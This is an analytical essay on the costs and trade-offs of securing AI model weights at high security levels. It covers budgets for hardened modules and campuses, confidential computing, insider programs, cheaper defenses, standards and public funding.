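Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* says that full-scale construction of SL5 facilities "would require tens of billions in funding". An ordinary gigawatt campus already costs that much, and the paper does not separate the cost of security from the cost of the computers. The estimate therefore gives a sense of the whole project's cost, but not of how much SL5 would add to it.

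### Two budgets

The budgets below compare a module holding one Vera Rubin rack with a campus with one gigawatt of server power. They use published prices for the computers and ordinary facilities. The amounts for enclosures, guards and specialists are illustrative assumptions, not quotes for a system that meets SL4 or SL5.

To compare purchases with running costs, Epoch AI converts each purchase into a yearly cost that covers replacement and financing. The yearly cost is 24% of the price for computers and 13% for buildings. In Epoch AI's model, a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, maintenance and staff.

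For the module, the assumptions are:

- The rack costs $9.1 million, Foxconn's figure, and uses up to 227 kilowatts.
- Ordinary construction, power and cooling cost $3.2 million, at Epoch AI's rate of $14 million per megawatt.
- The enclosure adds $1 million. This is more than four times the starting price of Adamo's module, to allow for heavier shielding, larger power filters and tamper sensors.
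- Two guards are on duty at all times, at $60 an hour each including overheads.
- Five security specialists cost $400,000 a year each.
- Confidential computing reduces output by 5%.

Electricity adds about $134,000 a year at Epoch AI's average price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, if the rack uses 71% of its maximum power on average. The module's budget excludes ordinary maintenance, taxes and land.

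For the campus, the enclosure adds 25%, or $3.5 billion, to the $14 billion of non-IT costs. That is about $1 million for each of Foxconn's 3,557 racks. The campus has 200 guards and escorts on duty at all times and employs 200 security specialists, at the same rates as the module. The speed loss is again 5%.

| Yearly cost | One-rack module | One-gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and ordinary facilities | $2.73 million | $8.5 billion |
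| Enclosure | $0.13 million | $455 million |
| Guards and escorts | $1.05 million | $105 million |
| Value of a 5% speed loss | $0.14 million | $425 million |
| Security specialists | $2.00 million | $80 million |
| Total | $6.05 million | $9.57 billion |
| Protection as a share of the total | 55% | 11% |
| Enclosure as a share of the total | 2% | 5% |

The enclosure makes up about 7% of the purchase price in both budgets. Its share of yearly costs is lower because a building lasts longer than the computers inside it. An owner who seals the module and retires it with its rack should write off the enclosure as quickly as the computers, which raises its yearly cost from $130,000 to about $240,000.

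Staff are the main expense at the small site. Two guards cost eight times as much each year as the enclosure, and they could watch ten racks for nearly the same money. A customer that already has a guarded building and a security team could therefore add a module for much less than this budget.

#### If the assumptions are wrong

The next table shows how protection's share of the yearly total changes when one assumption doubles and the others stay the same.

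| What doubles | One-rack module | One-gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 11% |
| Cost of the enclosure | 56% | 15% |
| Guards and escorts | 62% | 12% |
| Speed loss, from 5% to 10% | 56% | 15% |
| Security specialists | 66% | 12% |
| Cost of computers and ordinary facilities | 39% | 8% |

The result for the module depends mostly on staffing, while the result for the campus depends on construction and speed. Even if the campus enclosure cost twice as much as assumed, protection would be less than a sixth of the yearly total.

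The value of lost speed also depends on how long the IT equipment lasts. In Epoch AI's model, the data center's yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A 5% loss of speed would then be worth $650 million or $350 million a year.

A campus used for training could easily lose more than 5%. A 20% loss, within the range Verma and Drean measured, would cost $1.7 billion a year, nearly four times the enclosure's yearly cost. Each percentage point is worth $85 million a year, enough to pay more than 200 engineers at the assumed rate. A developer planning such a campus should measure the loss on its own training software before settling the rest of the security budget.

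### Slower repairs, slower research and later launches

Some costs don't appear in the budgets because they depend on how an organization works. If escorts and inspections slow repairs enough to keep an extra 1% of the campus's machines out of service, the developer loses another $85 million a year. In the module, one serious fault can stop the whole service until somebody with permission to enter arrives. A spare rack would avoid this, but at $9.1 million it would cost far more than the enclosure.

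Security reviews also delay software updates, including the ones that recover lost speed. The patches for SGLang and vLLM change code that handles decrypted weights, so a careful developer would audit them before approving the new version, and would run the slower one until then. A sealed module whose software can't be updated could stay slow until its owner retires it.

Engineers also lose some of their usual tools. Asad and Grunseid had no detailed GPU timing or profiling, so they had to measure performance from the CPU side or by total output. Engineers can still tune their software on ordinary machines with a less sensitive model, but they may miss problems that appear only in confidential mode.

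Restricting access to the weights, as the SL5 Task Force's draft proposes, can slow research even more. If a developer spends $1 million a year on each of 1,000 researchers and the rules make them 10% slower, it wastes $100 million a year in staff costs, about as much as the campus spends on guards. The loss could be much larger if the slowdown delays an important discovery, or much smaller if few of the researchers need direct access.

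Delay is expensive once the computers have arrived, because a finished campus costs about $23 million a day ($8.5 billion a year) even when it sits idle. A month of waiting for inspections would cost roughly $700 million, more than the enclosure costs in a year. Builders can avoid much of this cost by planning early enough to finish and test the shielding before the racks arrive.

For small sites, factory-built modules may shorten the wait. Adamo Security Group's *Rapid SCIF features five ready-to-build container SCIF options* gives a delivery time of eight to nine weeks after the customer approves the design, compared with six to nine months for a typical SCIF project. This is a manufacturer's estimate for a standard product and does not include accreditation. A module with enough power and cooling for an AI rack would probably take longer.

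A developer that launches later may also lose customers. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind competitors that don't, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Nevo proposes that the US government help develop the tools for SL5 in advance, without requiring companies to use them all immediately. This work would start with small pilot facilities that run trained models, so that engineers could find the expensive mistakes before anyone builds at full scale.

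## Which organizations can afford them, and what can the others do?

A startup can rent a machine with confidential computing by the hour, and the largest technology companies could build hardened campuses. Many organizations in between could pay for some protection but lack security specialists, influence over chipmakers, or control of the building that holds the weights.

| Organization | Can buy | Can rent | Main limits |
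|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud giants and the largest labs | Hardened campuses, large security teams and, for some, their own chips | Extra capacity from other cloud companies | Vetted staff, time, slower research |
| Smaller developers of closed models | A small security team, perhaps one hardened module | Confidential servers with up to eight GPUs | Money, specialists, no influence over chipmakers |
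| Firms that rent out computing | Accelerators with confidential computing, guards | Space in another company's building | Specialists, shared buildings |
| Governments and companies hosting another developer's model | Secure rooms or modules | Confidential cloud servers | The developer's trust, control of the keys |
| Startups and universities with fine-tuned models | Hardware login keys, a few servers | Confidential GPUs by the hour | Staff, open or shared buildings |

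A developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to protect them from theft. RAND (2024) sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can download. The developer may still want to protect its unreleased models and its customers' data, and to prevent tampering with the file people download.

### What limits each organization

#### Cloud giants and the largest labs

The biggest cloud companies already spend so much that protection would add little to the total. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites projections that their capital spending will surpass a trillion dollars by 2027. In the campus budget above, the enclosure for a one-gigawatt site cost $3.5 billion, so hardening ten such sites would cost $35 billion, or 3.5% of a trillion dollars. Labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing,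 so they would have to persuade a cloud company or a builder to include the enclosure, and would probably have to commit to the site for years.

Vetted staff may be harder to find than money. Thiergart argues that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that labs rely on many foreign engineers whom they could not replace. Dividing knowledge into small compartments, as intelligence agencies do, would reduce productivity too much. Engineers also don't want to move to the remote places where companies build data centers, so the SL5 Task Force's draft lets staff work from secure offices in cities.

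Google and Amazon can add security features to the accelerators they design. Other companies depend on a few suppliers, which weakens their bargaining position, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can block the host from accessing their memory without relying on the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE). NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on that TEE. Chipmakers need years to develop such features, so a lab has to ask for them before the design is final. A chipmaker may listen to a lab that orders billions of dollars' worth of chips, but it also has to please customers who care more about speed.

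Large labs can also afford to delay a release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that researchers will use the time to develop new protections, and that chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The article describes safeguards against unauthorized hacking, so the delay is not clear evidence of better protection for the weights. But it shows that a leading lab will postpone sales for security, which a company with one product and little cash could hardly do.

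#### Smaller developers of closed models

For a developer that earns $100 million a year, protecting the one-gigawatt campus would cost more than ten times its revenue, at about $1.07 billion a year in the earlier budget. Protecting the one-rack module would cost $3.3 million, or 3.3% of revenue, so the developer could afford to run a finished model in a module, but training usually takes many more racks.

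A smaller organization would probably train on rented machines, and weights are harder to protect during training than during inference. Its best option is to keep the training period short, encrypt every checkpoint, delete the ones it no longer needs, and move the finished model into a trusted execution environment (TEE). It cannot tell NVIDIA what to build, but it can use features that larger customers have asked for.

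Such a developer may not need SL5. If a free open-weight model can do nearly everything the developer's model does, a state has little reason to make stealing it a top priority. Criminals and unhappy employees are more likely thieves, so SL3 is a reasonable goal. This reasoning does not apply if the model has an unusual and dangerous ability, such as designing pathogens, even if the company is small.

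#### Firms that rent out computing

A firm that rents out GPUs can spread the cost of security over many customers. In the module's budget, guards and specialists cost $3.05 million a year for one rack. If a site with 100 racks needed three times as many staff, they would cost about $92,000 per rack each year, or 3.4% of the annual cost of a rack and its ordinary facilities. The firm's accelerators may already support confidential computing, in which case the remaining expense comes mostly from lost speed and from paying engineers to reduce that loss.

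*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes a three-way "trust dilemma" in data centers that serve many customers. Users, model owners and operators have the same worries about one another as the hospital, the AI lab and the IT department in the earlier example. If the operator doesn't properly clear a GPU's memory between customers, the next customer may be able to read part of the previous one's data, which could include weights.

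Confidential computing helps such a firm win customers who would not otherwise trust its administrators. It helps less if the firm leases space in a building shared with other companies. The landlord's staff may be able to reach the servers, and the firm may not have permission to add shielding or reinforce the walls. The firm could install locked, alarmed cages around its racks, which would slow an intruder but not block radio signals.

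#### Governments and companies hosting another developer's model

A government may already have guards, accredited rooms and staff with security clearances, so it can protect weights from outsiders better than most labs can, but the developer's main worry is the government itself. Brookings notes that host governments may have the legal power to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws don't always match US interests.

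A foreign site may also be attacked. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. TEEs and shielded walls don't protect against drones. After a strike, emergency crews and repair workers may need to enter quickly, so the developer should encrypt all drives beforehand in case somebody removes one.

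Brookings frames the choice as deciding which computing work belongs in which country, and under what conditions. A developer can apply the same reasoning to individual models. It might let a foreign government or a customer host an older model whose theft would do limited damage, and offer its newest model only from its own sites.

A private host, such as a hospital, can buy a server with confidential computing but may struggle to pay for round-the-clock guards. Unless the law or a poor network connection requires it to keep the model on site, it could rent a cloud server with the same feature instead. The model's developer would then rely on the cloud company's physical security rather than the hospital's.

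#### Startups and universities with fine-tuned models

Many startups and universities begin with a public model and train it further on their own data. If they use LoRA, the valuable part may be a small file of added weights, because a thief can download the public model. A 500-megabyte file crosses a one-megabit-per-second connection in 67 minutes, compared with 185 days for a two-terabyte model. An egress limit therefore gives these organizations little protection, and an employee can easily copy the file onto a phone.

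Renting a TEE is affordable. At Azure's spring 2026 price, a confidential machine with one H100 costs about $61,000 a year, far less than a security specialist's salary. Tinfoil (2026), a small provider, offers confidential machines with up to eight H200 or B200 GPUs and lets customers run their proprietary models on them. Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough for most fine-tuned models.

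Tinfoil's design does not let the operator log in remotely to the confidential machine, and attestation covers both the application's code and the model weights. One customer, Workshop Labs, fine-tunes public models on its clients' data inside these machines. The resulting weights never leave the machines, so even Workshop Labs cannot read them. This is a small commercial version of the lockout that Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggested for frontier models.

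Tinfoil said in spring 2026 that Azure and Google were the only large clouds offering confidential machines with GPUs, and that both limited customers to one H100. Tinfoil competes with them, and the market has changed since then. Tinfoil also complained that these systems are hard to set up, which is believable because a startup may have nobody who knows how to check an attestation. Paying a provider to handle this makes sense if the startup also secures the original weights file on its own computers.

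Universities are also hard to secure because students and visitors come and go, many research groups share one computer cluster, and academic buildings are meant to be open. A research group with a valuable unpublished model may get better protection from a rented confidential machine than from anything it could build on campus.

### Protecting users or protecting weights

The best-known confidential AI services protect users' data. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too complex for a phone or laptop. Apple ran it only in its own data centers until June 2026, when it extended the system to Google Cloud, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. CIO Dive (2026) reports that the new version uses Google's Titan security chip, Intel processors with TDX, and NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing, which NVIDIA identifies as Blackwell GPUs.

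Apple designs its own chips and could afford almost any data center, but it still rents computing capacity from Google Cloud. CIO Dive attributes this to Apple's need for more computing power. Google Cloud says the two companies built the serving platform with Intel and NVIDIA. A smaller customer could not expect that much help from suppliers.

Yagnik (2025) promises that nobody but the user, "not even Google", can access the user's data in Google's Private AI Compute system. According to InfoQ (2025), it uses an AMD-based TEE to isolate memory from the host, and Google has extended its Titanium security hardware to TPUs.

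These services use much of the same hardware that a developer would use to protect weights, but they use it to protect the user's data. The user's device verifies the server's attestation and then sends data that only that server can decrypt. This would work even if the company kept an unencrypted copy of the weights on an ordinary disk. To protect the weights, their owner has to encrypt every stored copy and release the key only after its own check of the server. One TEE can serve both purposes if engineers design it to support both checks.

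The two goals can also conflict. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging users' questions and the model's answers to detect distillation, but an operator cannot read such logs if its service hides conversations from it. An automated filter inside the TEE could look for suspicious requests, but it would struggle to link accounts in the same campaign if the service also hides who its users are. OpenAI has said its long-term plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages so that even OpenAI cannot read them. A developer that offers such a service for its best model may need to verify its customers' identities more strictly.

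Labs have published less detail about how they protect weights. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that access to its weights required two people's approval and that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding them. In May 2024 OpenAI proposed accelerators that would keep weights encrypted until they reached the chip, but it was not describing its own machines. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief appear in the acknowledgments of Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft, which suggests interest in SL5, although according to the draft an acknowledgment does not imply endorsement.

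### Cheaper defenses

Most alternatives to confidential computing and hardened enclosures cost less, and several address attacks that are more common. The table gives rough judgments for a company that develops its own model.

| Defense | Attackers it mainly stops | Cost | Loss of convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights | Intruders and insiders looking for a poorly guarded copy | Low | Researchers cannot keep their own copies |
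| Fewer people with access | Insiders, and thieves with stolen accounts | Low | High, unless staff can use a restricted interface |
| Two-person approval | A lone insider or a thief with one stolen account | Staff time | Delays, especially at night |
| Insider program | Disgruntled, bribed or planted employees | High | Slower hiring, less privacy at work |
| Hardware login keys | Thieves who trick staff into revealing passwords | About $100 per person | Slight |
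| Serving only through an interface | Dishonest customers and hosts | Lost sales to customers who need the model on site | Customers must send their data elsewhere |
| Homomorphic encryption | Anyone who controls the machine, including its owner | Often thousands of times more computing | Too slow for large models |
| Confidential computing | Administrators and remote intruders | Lost speed, software engineers | Harder debugging |
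| Hardened enclosure | Visitors with tools, eavesdroppers | Construction, guards | Slower repairs and access |

#### Copies and logins

RAND wants developers to gather all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems by SL2, because many later safeguards depend on this step. It costs little, but not all labs had taken it by May 2025, when Thiergart said labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. Storing weights there is risky. RAND notes that the breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, began on an employee's home computer, where attackers used a flaw in a media program that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

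Passwords are an even easier target. According to RAND, criminals could rent a service for $400 a month that gets past common forms of multifactor authentication, in which a user confirms a login with something like a code from a phone. The service shows the victim a fake login page and passes whatever they type to the real one. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber by deceiving an employee in a similar way, despite an authentication app.

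A hardware login key, a small device that signs a message from the website, defeats this trick. The signature covers the site's address, so one made for a fake site doesn't work on the real one, even if the victim notices nothing wrong. At roughly $50 per key, a company of 1,000 people would spend about $100,000 to give everyone a key and a spare. The keys don't stop malicious software on a computer where an employee has already logged in, so the company still has to keep its computers secure.

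#### People with access

Reducing the number of people with access to the weights leaves fewer employees to bribe or deceive. RAND says this can be much easier with a restricted interface that lets researchers work with the weights without opening the file.

Some tasks still require direct access, and two-person approval prevents one employee from doing them alone. If a company handles 20 such requests a day and the second person spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take about 830 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that costs $167,000, less than half the yearly cost of one security specialist in the budget above. But approval works only if the second person pays attention, and someone who approves 20 requests a day may stop reading them.

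An insider program vets staff before they ask for access and monitors them afterward. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff, based on how much each person could expose. The lowest tier gets ordinary background checks and a confidentiality agreement. Investigators interview employees in the top two tiers, along with their references. The company monitors the most trusted staff intensively and may restrict what they do after they leave. A small developer cannot run this program for everyone, but it could thoroughly vet the five or ten people who can reach the weights.

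AI agents complicate insider programs. Guo and Tomlinson count agents as insiders because agents act autonomously. If a company lets an agent maintain the servers that hold its weights, it should limit the agent's access as strictly as an employee's, and a person should give the second approval.

#### Serving only through an interface

A developer can refuse to let anyone else hold its weights, which would have prevented the Meta and Mistral leaks described earlier. It would lose customers who cannot send their data to the developer, but it would need no TEE in a building it doesn't control. For a small developer without the staff to supervise customers' sites, this is probably the best policy for its most valuable model.

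The remaining danger is distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods reduced the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. This is a large improvement if it lasts, but the biggest campaign Anthropic described in September involved 151 million exchanges. A 90% reduction would still leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the three companies it accused in February collected together, and a 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million.

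#### Computing on encrypted weights

With homomorphic encryption, a machine can add and multiply encrypted numbers without the key, and only someone with the key can read the result. In principle, this would protect weights even from an owner who opened the server and recorded everything in its memory.

The computation is slow because each encrypted number is much larger than the original, and repeated multiplication adds errors that the machine has to remove. The slowdown depends on the method and hardware, but is often a factor of thousands or more. Even at a factor of 1,000, matching one $9.1 million Vera Rubin rack would take 1,000 racks, which would cost $9.1 billion.

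Homomorphic encryption is slow, and most proposals for private AI encrypt the user's question but leave the weights readable on the server, so they protect the user instead of the developer. If the developer encrypts the weights too, someone with the right key has to decrypt each answer. The host then can't run the model independently, which removes one of the main reasons for sending it the weights. For now, homomorphic encryption might suit a small model that answers a few very sensitive questions, but not a frontier model.

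### What to pay for first

RAND advises organizations to put mature safeguards in place for one security level before investing in the next, because cost and effort rise steeply with each level. The LastPass and Uber breaches support this advice, since a thief who can log in as a researcher doesn't need to intercept radio signals from a server.

Thiergart and colleagues argue that developers should start work on SL5 facilities and chips now, because they cannot add them at short notice. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, if developers continue as they are, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research, when the weights would be far more valuable to a foreign state.

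The two positions are closer than they seem, because RAND makes an exception for organizations that must reach several levels within a few years. It advises them to begin the slowest measures while they finish the earlier ones. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which organizations the exception covers. It probably covers the largest labs, since their best models may already interest the most capable states and a building takes years. A smaller developer that plans for SL5 while its employees keep weights on laptops has its priorities wrong.

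Starting early has drawbacks even for a rich company. The same security engineers may have to advise the architects, negotiate with chipmakers and fix the current login system. The company may also commit to the wrong design, because the SL5 draft still leaves important questions unanswered and the US government is revising its rules for secure rooms.

A large lab can reduce that risk by first taking steps that keep its options open. It can write security features into its contracts with chipmakers, choose sites with a wide perimeter, leave space for shielding and power filters, and start vetting the staff it will need. These steps cost little compared with the $23 million a day lost when a finished campus stands idle during rebuilding. The lab can wait to order the shielding until the specifications are more settled.

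### Who may have to pay

#### Standards and commitments

Guo and Tomlinson's analysis, a July 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends confidential computing. Private companies don't have to follow it, but it could affect spending if federal agencies write its recommendations into their contracts. The draft leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to a separate project, so it doesn't recommend building hardened enclosures.

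The European standards organization ETSI has published a more specific document, TS 104 033. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, it covers models in storage, in transit and during processing, forbids remote access to root accounts (the most powerful administrator accounts), and includes decryption that works only on particular hardware. Technical specifications are normally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. This one could be especially useful to a small company, which can ask a cloud provider to meet it instead of writing its own requirements.

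Older standards do not fit AI training well. The Foundation for American Innovation found that developers either treat their sites like ordinary data centers or invent their own controls. It recommends adding AI-specific rules to NIST's catalog of security controls, as the SL5 draft does. A company that already follows the catalog would then pay only to meet the new rules.

Developers' promises have been weaker. Nevo wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures even for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies have since revised their policies, but they can revise them again when security becomes expensive.

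#### Rules that would make developers pay

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then rates four approaches for AI.

| Approach | Who would have to comply | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
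| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the US government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues consider the first approach the most likely to protect against foreign states, but warn that strict rules could keep small firms out of the market. A rule based on a model's abilities rather than the company's size would exempt most small developers. It would still apply to one that built a dangerous model on a small budget, and it should, because theft of that model could do just as much harm.

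Governments could also reward companies that reach a certain security level. Thiergart suggests cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. These would attract companies building large campuses, which need both, but would not help a startup that rents a few GPUs.

#### Public money and shared facilities

Nevo wants the US Department of Defense or Department of Energy to pay for the small pilot facilities mentioned earlier. In an emergency, these could also house a model whose developer discovered after training that it was too dangerous for an ordinary data center. If the pilots succeeded, the government would own full-scale SL5 facilities and operate them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories.

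The argument for public funding is Nevo's earlier point that much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company. The objection is that taxpayers would be subsidizing some of the world's richest companies. A fair compromise would be to charge large labs the full cost of their share of a facility and reserve subsidies for smaller developers and universities.

Sharing a site would solve the staffing problem for organizations that can't hire their own guards and specialists. But it would put several developers' weights in one place, giving a spy more to gain from a single break-in. Each developer would need its own protected area, and its own keys if it didn't want to trust the government or a competitor with its weights. The site would also need rules for whose models run first when computing is scarce.

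The government could help many more developers by paying for knowledge that they can all use. Nevo wants it to share some of its tamper protection technology with chipmakers, fund laboratories that try to break AI hardware, and have its own hackers test important AI systems every quarter. If this work led a chipmaker to fix a flaw, the fix could better protect every later customer, including a startup that rents one GPU.
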